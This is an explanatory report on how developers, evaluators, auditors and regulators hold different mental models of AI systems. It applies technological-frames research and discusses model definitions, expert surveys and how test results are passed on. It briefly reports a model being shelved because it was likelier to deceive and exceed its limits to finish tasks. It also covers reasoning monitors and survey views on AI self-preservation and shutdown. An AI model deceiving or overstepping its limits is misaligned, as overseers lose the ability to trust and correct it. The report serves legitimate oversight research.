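# Mismatched Mental Models of AI Systems Among Developers, Evaluators and Regulators

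## What technological frames are and who oversees AI

People who build, test or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) each have a mental model of it, which is a working picture of what the technology is and how it behaves. People who trained in the same field and work on the same problems tend to have similar mental models, and researchers who study technology in organisations call the part that a group shares a technological frame. Groups can have different frames for a long time without noticing, because people rarely state what they take for granted. These differences could matter a good deal for AI oversight, the checks by which people inside and outside a developer find, report and act on problems. An engineer measures something, a safety team interprets the number, an outside tester tries to repeat the measurement and an official decides whether to act, but they may mean different things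 by "the model".

### Frames, congruence and incongruence

Orlikowski and Gash (1993), in *Technological Frames*, started from the premise in social psychology that people act on their interpretation of a thing, whether or not that interpretation is right. They defined a technological frame as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that members of an organisation use to understand technology. A frame covers the technology itself and the conditions, purposes and expected consequences of its use in a particular setting. Two hospitals with the same software could therefore have different frames for it.

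Only individuals have mental models, so the idea of a group sharing one needs explaining. Orlikowski and Gash borrowed Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which relatives look alike even if no single feature appears in every face. Similarly, people share a frame if some core of their assumptions, expectations and knowledge is similar. A frame lets people act in ambiguous situations without working everything out afresh, but it can also blind them. Executives at the calculator company Facit were so convinced that their mechanical machines were superior that they did not take electronic calculators seriously until the firm was close to failure.

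Frames are congruent when they align in structure and content. They align in structure when groups use the same categories, for instance when both think about a tool's reliability, and in content when groups fill those categories in similar ways, for instance when both expect the tool to fail now and then. Congruent frames need not be identical, so an engineer and a manager can have congruent frames even if the engineer knows far more. Frames are incongruent when they differ in an important way on some key aspect of the technology. For example, managers may expect a new system to transform the business while staff believe it is meant to speed up and control their work. Or technologists may know that a database is easy to reshape, while users, who only ever see one fixed screen, reasonably conclude that it is rigid.

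A frame can also contradict itself. Orlikowski and Gash call this inconsistency and distinguish it from incongruence, which occurs between groups. They did not say how large a difference must be to count as incongruence. This is a weakness in the concept, because anyone who looks back at a failed project will find some difference between the groups involved. Orlikowski and Gash expected incongruence to lead to difficulties and conflict, and other researchers have since examined this in other organisations.

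### Lotus Notes at "Alpha"

The evidence in the 1993 paper comes from Alpha, the pseudonym of a consulting firm with more than 10,000 people. The firm had bought Notes, a Lotus Development Corporation program, for all its consultants and support staff. Notes combined email with shared databases and online discussions. Alpha's leaders hoped it would spread expertise through the firm, where consultants in different offices often worked on similar client problems without knowing of one another's solutions.

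Orlikowski did the fieldwork in one large office from February to June 1991, starting before Notes arrived there. *Learning from Notes* (Orlikowski, 1992) reports 91 interviews of about an hour each, including repeat interviews with some people. Of these, 59 were with consultants and administrators, and 32 were with technologists, the staff who set the firm's computing standards and kept its systems running. She also sat in on meetings and training classes, and could watch database activity through a dial-up connection.

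Orlikowski and Gash sorted each group's statements into categories suggested by the interviews, compared the groups, and then sorted again. This produced three domains: what the technology is, why the organisation adopted it, and how people use it from day to day. The researchers had earlier drawn up seven categories from the literature, but they found only two of those at Alpha. They regard the three domains as fairly general, but the mismatch with their earlier list is a reason to treat the domains as a starting point when studying another technology. Managers and consultants saw Notes in much the same way, which the researchers had not expected. The large differences were between technologists and users.

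The firm's chief information officer had bought an ordinary electronic mail system only weeks before he saw a demonstration of Notes and knew "in an hour that it was a breakthrough product". Some of his staff at first thought it was an email program but changed their minds while installing it. Users a few weeks away from receiving Notes had far less information. One asked whether it was a new version of the Lotus spreadsheet 1-2-3, another called it "big email", and several said they knew nothing about it. They understood the new program in terms of the programs they already had, which were tools for individual use.

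The two groups also differed on why the firm had bought Notes. Technologists spoke of changing Alpha's culture and how it served clients. Users who had a view expected small gains in efficiency, and one manager predicted that it would replace the fax as the fax had replaced the telex. Others doubted that it would help at all in a business they saw as dependent on personal relationships.

The technologists' beliefs about daily use determined how much training users got. They thought that the program was intuitive, that busy consultants would resent classes and that people would discover uses by experimenting. With limited staff and money, they put installation first and equipped about an office a week, with no pilot. According to Orlikowski, users could choose between a videotape with a workbook and a class of up to four hours. Both covered the mechanics of mail, editing and browsing databases,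 much as a spreadsheet course would, and neither dealt with working as a group. The training therefore confirmed users' existing view of the program as a personal tool. There were also no written rules on confidentiality or the quality of shared data. The technologists assumed that the firm's existing norms would carry over, while consultants worried that a colleague in another city might rely on an outdated memo with their name on it.

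By the end of the five months, people in the office had taken up email with enthusiasm, but hardly anyone was sharing expertise through the databases. Technologists were waiting for users to invent applications, while users expected the technologists to show them some. The technologists ran lively discussion databases on viruses and hardware faults, which probably made it harder for them to see what the consultants were missing.

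The technologists' own frame was also inconsistent. They promised to transform the business, but when asked how they would judge success, they counted installations: 6,000 users, 100 servers and about 200 databases. Orlikowski and Gash attribute this to the firm assessing its technologists on whether the technology ran. Users were more consistent. They expected modest business benefits and asked for evidence of them, such as higher fees, new clients or a lighter workload.

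The study covers one office in the first months of one program. The researchers inferred the frames largely from interviews with the same people whose behaviour the frames are supposed to explain, and they had no second office where the groups agreed to use as a comparison. The study shows in detail how a difference in frames can shape decisions about training and use, but not how much of the outcome the difference caused.

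### AI models, AI systems and the people around them

Even the basic terms for AI cause trouble. An AI model is the trained component, made up of an architecture (the arrangement of computations) and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An AI system is the model together with the software, tools, instructions and safeguards around it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) drew much the same distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* after screening 896 academic papers and reading more than 80 policy documents and standards. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

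European law makes a similar distinction. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. The conference version of *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* points out that the Act does not define "AI model", although its definition of a general-purpose model depends on the term. It is also unclear where a system ends. Lawyers at Slaughter and May note that at one extreme every device connected to the internet could belong to a single system, and at the other every function inside a program could be a separate system. The European Commission has, however, settled that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, fall under the existing definitions.

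The distinction matters for remedies. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, it objected to OpenAI's use of personal data to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI added disclosures to the service, and the authority let it return. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not affect it.

Five groups do most AI oversight. Lab engineers train the model and build the system. Lab safety teams at the same company test for dangerous abilities and for poor alignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intend. Outside evaluators measure what a model or system does. For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and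 the alignment of its models.

Auditors check a system or an organisation against stated criteria, which is different from measuring it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of a leading developer as one in which a third party with deep access to non-public information rigorously verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper sets out four levels of audit, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. It concludes that today's best assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries.

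Regulators make and enforce binding rules. Government evaluators may not, though the two are easily confused. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models for three years, but it writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes voluntary American tests of models' hacking abilities. The European Union goes further. Under its Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing, as Fortune (2026) reported.

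### One finding, from test to decision

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows how a finding about an AI system passes from one group to another. OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a rulebook for dangerous capabilities, and an early assessment suggested that Astra might reach the level called Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI set up monitors that read the model's written reasoning during training, evaluation and later use, and could trigger intervention by a security team. It also committed to having government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

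After more evaluations, OpenAI had concluded by 1 September, the date of its *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold for a Critical rating. "With the right tools and access", the model could find unknown security holes and devise attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction along the way. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. It released the model on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, lists the Critical rating first among the things readers should know.

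The people involved had to understand parts of one another's work. The words "with the right tools and access" mean that the finding applies to the model in a particular set-up, so the safety team had to know what the testers had connected to it. Whoever set the conditions for release had to understand that monitors and access limits change the system but not the model's ability. An outside tester needs to know whether the safeguards are switched on in the version being tested, because a low score could reflect either a weak model or a strong safeguard. Officials have to know that "Critical" is a grade in one company's rulebook and has no fixed meaning in law. Much of this information appears in a system card, the document on testing that a developer publishes with a model. A system card may be what sociologists call a boundary object, something that several groups use together while each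 reads it in its own way.

A finding can also stop a release. Later in September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, its results in tests of alignment were poor. Compared with its predecessors, it was likelier to deceive and to overstep its limits in order to finish a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

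That objection concerns authority, and it is hard to tell who has it even within the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the rulebooks that developers write for themselves, found it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Most of the rulebooks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. A safety team can therefore understand a test result and still not know whose interpretation will determine what the company does.

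### Four causes that look alike

Oversight can fail because people have different frames, but also because they lack information, have conflicting interests or lack the skill to do the job. From outside, these causes can look the same, since any of them can lead an evaluator to pass a model that should have failed or a regulator not to act on a warning. They call for different remedies, and Orlikowski and Gash advised distinguishing incongruence caused by politics from incongruence caused by poor information.

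Missing information is the easiest problem to recognise. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get access to test the two companies' new models. Without access, an institute cannot assess a model, even if its staff and the developers' engineers understand each other well. Some consultants at Alpha learned from the *Wall Street Journal* that their firm had bought Notes.

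People can hold different frames even when they have the same complete information. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, argues that auditors should examine the organisations that build AI, whereas current practice examines individual models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, in *Scaling Laws*). Two competent auditors with the same files and no stake in the result could still disagree on whether a developer's chaotic internal reporting belongs in their findings, because one thinks they are auditing the organisation and the other thinks they are auditing the model.

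People with conflicting interests may understand each other very well. An evaluator who depends on a developer for future access has a reason to play down a bad result, and the developer has a reason to want that. OpenAI has evidently considered this problem, since its protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a procedure for disputes.

Even when everyone agrees on the task, has the documents and wants it done properly, too few people may have the skill to do it. Fortune lists finding enough qualified auditors among the tasks facing Brundage's institute. Alpha's technologists amused each other with the story of a senior consultant who picked up a computer mouse and pointed it at the screen like a remote control.

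One way to identify the cause of a disagreement is to ask what would end it. If handing over the documents would end it, the cause was missing information; if changing who gains or loses would, the cause was interest; if training or hiring would, the cause was skill. A disagreement that outlasts all of these may well reflect a difference in frames. In practice the causes can't be isolated this neatly, as the case of Alpha shows. Orlikowski found that consultants there had to charge nearly every hour to a client, and they could not charge for time spent learning Notes. Those below the top rank also competed for a few promotions, and one consultant said that anyone who put their knowledge into a shared database would lose power. The technologists, who did share knowledge through Notes, faced none of these pressures. Because the two groups differed in both frames and incentives, comparing them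 cannot show which explains the difference in how they used Notes.

The evidence from the firm's principals, its most senior consultants, is mixed on whether incentives explain how people used Notes. Principals had already won their promotions, so they had less to fear from sharing. Orlikowski found that people used Notes mainly as a personal tool, except at the highest rank, which suggests that incentives mattered. But one principal told her that the principals in that group were using the program as a typewriter and were not sure what else it could do, which rivalry does not explain.

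The causes also reinforce one another. Consultants who heard nothing official about Notes interpreted it in terms of the spreadsheets and email they already knew. An evaluator without access to a new AI model may likewise judge it by what earlier models could do. Supplying the missing facts later may not be enough to correct these interpretations. Orlikowski and Gash cite research that found people's early interpretations of a technology quickly become fixed as they build them into their routines, and are hard to change afterwards.

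## What each group takes an AI model to be

### How researchers and policy documents define AI

Officials can go on applying a legal definition, and the early understanding of a technology behind it, for years after the technology has changed. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) asked whether AI researchers and policy documents define "AI" the same way. They surveyed the researchers in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

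A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguishes definitions of AI that compare a machine with people from those that compare it with an ideal. A definition of the first kind might count a machine as AI if it does things that require intelligence when humans do them. One of the second kind might require the machine to reach a set goal as well as possible, by whatever method. A route planner that checks millions of alternatives is AI by this second standard, although no driver plans a journey that way.

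In the first survey, of 98 researchers, only 18 wrote a definition of their own, and 13 of those used an ideal standard. In the second, 86 researchers chose between four ready-made definitions, and 65% preferred one of the two based on an ideal. Krafft and colleagues then read 40 policy documents, and 57% of the definitions they found compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. A cruder check gave a similar result, with the word "human" appearing in 62% of the documents' definitions and 28% of the researchers'.

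The difference could affect which machines a law covers. In the first survey, 80% of researchers agreed that automated licence plate readers are AI, and 74% agreed that software that compares police booking photos is. Yet earlier research by members of the same team had found that government employees did not think of either as AI. An official with that view would not think to apply an AI law to a licence plate reader. Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on human likeness would draw attention to hypothetical future machines and away from systems already in use. That worry is partly out of date, because chatbots that converse and write code are now in daily use and such a definition easily covers them, though it could still miss licence plate readers.

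The study did not survey any policymakers, so it is weaker evidence about their views than its title suggests. The documents came from an inventory that included companies and campaign groups as well as governments. Of the four sample definitions in the second survey, the one about systems that act to achieve specific goals came from the European Commission, and the one about imitating human intelligence came from Deutsche Telekom. About a third of the researchers also preferred a definition based on human likeness, so the two sides overlapped a good deal.

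Lawmakers' definitions have since moved closer to those of researchers. Krafft and colleagues recommended a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which describes an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. In their 2026 review, Sun and colleagues traced how that wording passed into American guidance and the EU AI Act. The two groups now define an AI system in fairly similar ways, at least on paper, but they agree much less on what a model is.

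### Where the model ends

In the OECD's 2019 account, a model was a representation of the world outside the AI system. This description fits an older design in which one component predicts the results of possible actions and another uses those predictions to choose an action. It does not fit large language models well, because developers rely on them to carry out the task itself. Developers call them models mainly because their design descends from earlier work on modelling language.

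The OECD broadened its definition, and Sun and colleagues found five descriptions of a model in its 2024 explanatory memorandum. One describes a model as a core component of a system, another as a representation of something, and another as any function that turns inputs into outputs. In the memorandum, the OECD acknowledges that people interpret the word differently and deliberately leaves questions of liability to others. That was reasonable for a document with no legal force, but the EU based its AI Act on the same family of definitions and attached separate duties to models and systems.

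Developers are inconsistent too. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has published "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still called its Gemini 3 Pro document a model card, although the document describes safety filters that belong to the product around the model. A regulator who read all three companies' documents could easily conclude that Google had tested something different from the other two.

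Sun and colleagues count only the trained parameters and architecture as the model. The standing instructions a company gives a chatbot and any database the chatbot searches for answers are therefore part of the system. A small set of extra parameters that someone trains and attaches to a finished model counts as part of the model. Filters on inputs and outputs are harder to classify because some contain their own trained parameters, but Sun and colleagues treat safety filters as system components even when a developer sells them with the model.

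Under European law, a company's duties can depend on where the line between model and system is drawn. Suppose a company builds a customer service assistant on another developer's model. If it only writes instructions and connects the assistant to its own files, it has built a system without changing the model. If it trains the model further on its own data, it may become the provider of a new model and take on documentation and other duties. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for this of one third of the computing power used for the original training. But as Sun and colleagues point out, a small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal and even disable its safeguards. A company could do that and stay far below the threshold.

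Some proposals would use the amount of computation that went into a modified model to decide whether it counts as a new one. Others would use how much its behaviour changed, or the kind of modification. Each criterion implies a different view of what makes a model the same model. An engineer who has watched an hour of training undo months of safety work may find the computation criterion absurd, while an official may like it because computing power is easy to count.

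In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app that used another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that any language model can produce sexual text and that their app merely exposed this ability. The prosecution pointed to the instructions they had given the model, how they had set its safety limits, and the app's design. The court agreed that these choices had drawn out the explicit conversations and held the developers responsible.

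Both sides may have understood well how the app worked, so this is not a clear case of incongruent frames. The defendants had an incentive to describe the model as they did, because that account might have kept them out of prison. If the company that trained the model had been on trial, its lawyers would have had every reason to argue the reverse.

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, also benefited from arguing that its recognition algorithm was separate from its database of numerical descriptions of people's faces. A settlement in the United States restricted access to the database but left Clearview free to sell the algorithm. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the numerical descriptions as biometric data about identifiable people, and the company cannot operate there. Sun and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to privacy law, and Clearview's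 commercial interest is enough to explain its argument. The mixed naming of model cards is better evidence of a difference in frames, because no company seems to gain from it.

### Tool or agent

People can agree on what a model consists of and still expect very different things from it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. The questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

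Field found that beliefs about AI tended to cluster into two views. The first is that AI is a controllable tool, that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The second is that AI is an agent that people may not be able to control, that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as a tool also tended to want AGI sooner.

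Field calls these two distinct worldviews, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation reached 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents also gave answers from both sets. Field reports that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract has 78%), while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, a sensible position that fits neither worldview.

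The survey also tested knowledge of ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An AI meant to cure a disease and an AI meant to win at chess would both do better if they had more computing power and nobody switched them off. This would be true even if neither had a built-in wish to survive. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that share was larger, since 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the rest knew at least a little.

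Someone unfamiliar with this argument may take "self-preservation" to mean something like an animal's fear of death, and dismiss it for that reason. The survey offers some support for this. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

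Causation could just as well run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's own experiment gives some reason to doubt that exposure changes minds. Each participant read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, but the result fits the earlier finding that people's first interpretations of a technology are hard to change.

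### Engineers and safety researchers

Field also reported average answers by profession. The scale runs from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement in Field's survey | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
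| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers and industry respondents differed by two points on whether the risks are overstated, but by only about a third of a point on whether AI will develop drives for self-preservation. Industry respondents were much more inclined to believe that people could turn off an AI with such drives, so part of the disagreement may be about the controls around a model more than the model itself. They were also slightly less inclined than safety researchers to call safety work a waste of time, contrary to the stereotype of engineers who resent it.

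Safety researchers leaned towards thinking that today's methods could produce AGI, and industry respondents leaned against it. When asked about "advanced AI", a safety researcher may therefore imagine a more capable version of a current language model, while an engineer may imagine something that nobody has invented yet, in which case they would be answering different questions.

These findings come from very few people. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, allowing for rounding, which suggests that seven of them responded. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. The survey also did not compare engineers with safety staff at the same AI company, the comparison that matters most for oversight.

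Field relates the results to researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach and a philosophy approach to AI safety. The engineering approach starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. The philosophy approach starts from very advanced systems and allows thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. An engineer might therefore call a system safe once it shows no known faults, while a safety researcher might not, because nobody knows how a more capable successor would behave. If they don't notice that they mean different things by "safe", the researcher is likely to think the engineer careless, and the engineer to think the researcher alarmist.

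### AI companies and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered what would happen if AI automated AI research. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system builds a better one, faster each time.

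Most participants expected AI to become very good at coding first, then take over parts of research under human direction, and eventually run whole projects. They differed on how hard the later steps would be. Researchers at the companies mostly thought gradual improvement would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. One PhD student thought that AI could not produce the kind of idea that changes a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance.

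The two groups also differed in what they could comfortably discuss. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged conversations about AI improving itself, while an academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants reported that colleagues at their own institutions mostly shared their views, as one would expect if each group had its own way of thinking about AI.

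Some of the difference between these frames exists before anyone is hired. Several participants mentioned that people who believe in rapid progress leave universities to join the companies. Incentives matter too. Sceptics among the participants noted that companies depend on investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems can do, while academics work in a culture that rewards criticism. Company staff also had better information. A former company researcher attributed the difference to having seen the progress from inside, among colleagues who remembered the objections of two and four years earlier and had seen them proved wrong.

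Events since the interviews have favoured the company researchers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Amodei has a commercial interest in saying so, but his company's figures also support the claim. By August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work, which means doing most of a task from start to finish after a general request. At least some of the disagreement in 2025 therefore arose because some participants had seen evidence that others had not. This gap in access could grow, since half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use.

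The numbers from these interviews call for some care, because one researcher developed the themes alone and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 participants regarded automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but Bodkin and colleagues, using a chart in the same paper, counted 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk.

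The participants also disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. An inspector needs a limit precise enough to check, but several researchers thought that precision would defeat the limit's purpose. A forecaster told Field and colleagues, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to address. Almost all participants preferred measures that would make companies' work more visible, such as mandatory reporting.

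Regulators might well have answered differently, but neither they nor auditors took part in the interviews, and Field's survey had no separate category for them. Krafft and colleagues compared researchers with documents, rather than with people who could be asked follow-up questions. None of this research put the same questions to engineers and regulators, to engineers and auditors, or to evaluators and regulators. Nor did it compare evaluators with auditors, although these two groups could easily confuse each other's work. The best-documented difference is between companies and universities, but most of the academics involved have no formal part in oversight.

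### How well developers know their own systems

Evaluators, auditors and officials all depend on a developer's staff to explain how its systems work, and they usually assume that the staff know. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its main codebase, up from the low single digits in February 2025. OpenAI and Google have reported that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

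Some of the people who direct this work say they are losing track of it. Bodkin and colleagues collected several such statements. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he barely looks at raw code and that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who writes as roon, said that people there were still reading the code a generation or so of models ago, but now have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read what another has produced.

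Bodkin and colleagues chose these remarks to support a proposal for new audits, and three people are too few to represent thousands. But they also found some broader evidence. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had risen while the number of human review comments per line had fallen. Fewer comments could mean that the code is better, but could also mean that reviewers are reading less of it. Anthropic's definition of a task that Claude leads requires a human to supervise, correct and approve the work, but not to understand it.

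In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment on how AI help affects understanding. They recruited 52 programmers through an online work platform to learn Trio, a Python library they had never used, for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a random half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution to both. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on the concepts, reading code and finding errors.

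Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reported in its summary of the study that the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill a person needs most when checking AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. Everyone with AI completed both tasks, though, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

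Shen and Tamkin had difficulty getting participants to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of those who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway, and in the second about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to another platform and check screen recordings before they could run the main experiment.

The study did not test staff at AI companies. Its participants spent about an hour on a small problem in an unfamiliar library, whereas a lab engineer may have years of experience with a system and may have designed the part that the AI is now extending. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Current coding agents do far more of the work without stopping for questions, and Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less from using them. The unaided group did better on average even among people with seven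 or more years of coding experience, as it did among beginners.

Checking AI-written code may also be harder than checking other code. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites a study in which undergraduates did significantly worse at finding and fixing errors in code from language models than at programming tasks set by their teachers. The paper also distinguishes obtaining a working program from understanding its assumptions and the ways it can fail. An evaluator who tests only whether the program works will not notice if the developer lacks that understanding.

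Results varied widely with how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use. Four people who simply had the AI write the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors were the slowest group and scored lowest, at 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as much as the people who had no AI, and took 22 minutes. These groups are too small for the exact scores to mean much, and people who ask about concepts may be better learners to begin with.

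The highest average, 86%, came from just two people. Like the four people who delegated everything, they had the AI write the code, but they then asked it questions until they understood the result. Both groups ended up with working programs. An auditor who examined only the finished code could not have told which programmers understood it, which is why Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to question the people responsible.

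## How the same test result is read by different groups

A test score, like finished code, does not show how it was produced. People infer that from what they already assume about AI, so a tester and an official may explain the same score differently.

### From the tester to the official

Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 100 computer security tasks and it solves 62. A safety team writes up the result, an editor condenses it for the system card, and an adviser condenses the card for an official who must decide whether the model needs extra restrictions. The official reads only that the model scored 62% on a hacking test.

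The evaluator knows the test settings because they wrote the model's instructions, set the temperature (how random its word choices are) and capped the length of its answers. A model that reaches the cap halfway through a correct solution gets no credit, so a low cap can turn successes into failures. The safety team may leave these settings out of its report because everyone on the team uses the same ones.

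The evaluator also gave the model, say, a command line and an hour for each task. An official who knows AI as a chatbot may picture it answering questions about hacking, when it was running programs. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that an agent that can do a task may still fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a check meant to keep software out) or a limit on how often it can use a service. The evaluator can check the logs to see how many of the 38 failures happened this way, but the official can't.

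To measure what the model can do, the evaluator may have switched off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. If the briefing omits this, the official may think the public version will hack on request. If the safeguards were on, some of the 38 failures may have been refusals. Reports often don't specify whether the safeguards were on. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models and found that only seven specified the evaluators' resources, such as time, computing power and level of access to the model.

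A result can also be passed on without the version of the model that was tested. The evaluator may have tested a snapshot from some weeks before release, and the company may have trained the model further since then. The model's name is little help in identifying the version, because different sources write it differently. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that appears as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". None of the 20 reports in *Audit Cards* specified what would make its results obsolete, such as a certain amount of further training.

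When the score reaches the official, it may also be unclear what the test was built to measure. The evaluator's tasks might be puzzles with planted flaws, while the official wants to know whether the model would help a criminal attack a hospital. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a score can overstate or understate what a model can do. Developers can train for tasks precise enough to be graded automatically, so a model may do better on the test than on messier work. But evaluators who run hundreds of tasks cannot spend much on each one, and a determined attacker could. The official needs to know the best result someone could get with the model, and 62% is an average.

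Such details can have a large effect on published scores. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, which means between about 77 wrong answers and about 6. Reuel and colleagues think differences in set-up are the likely cause.

### What different readers ask for

*Evaluation Cards* also draws on interviews, held between February and April 2026, with people who produce or use test results. The abstract mentions 10 interviews, but the main text mentions 12 and the table of participants lists 12 people. Seven of the 12 did technical work, two worked on policy and three did both.

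The two groups wanted many of the same things. Everyone except a policy assistant in Europe asked whether others could repeat a test, and people in both groups wanted to know whether scores from different sources were comparable. Several technical participants asked for more detail on methods and scoring. All the policy participants wanted to know who had reported a result, and they were the main ones to ask whether a score came with enough documentation to interpret it. They also agreed that policymakers need clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical material.

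Even when the groups used the same category, they probably wanted it for different reasons. An evaluator who asks whether a test is repeatable may need the exact settings to rerun it. An official will almost never rerun a test and more likely wants to know whether to trust the result. In Orlikowski and Gash's terms, the two frames are similar in structure but differ in content.

The interviews may well understate the differences. The three people who did both kinds of work run or lead evaluations at government agencies, so they know far more about testing than most officials do. No participant's listed job involves enforcing rules. The researchers also found participants through their own networks, which are likely to include people who already care about how others report evaluations.

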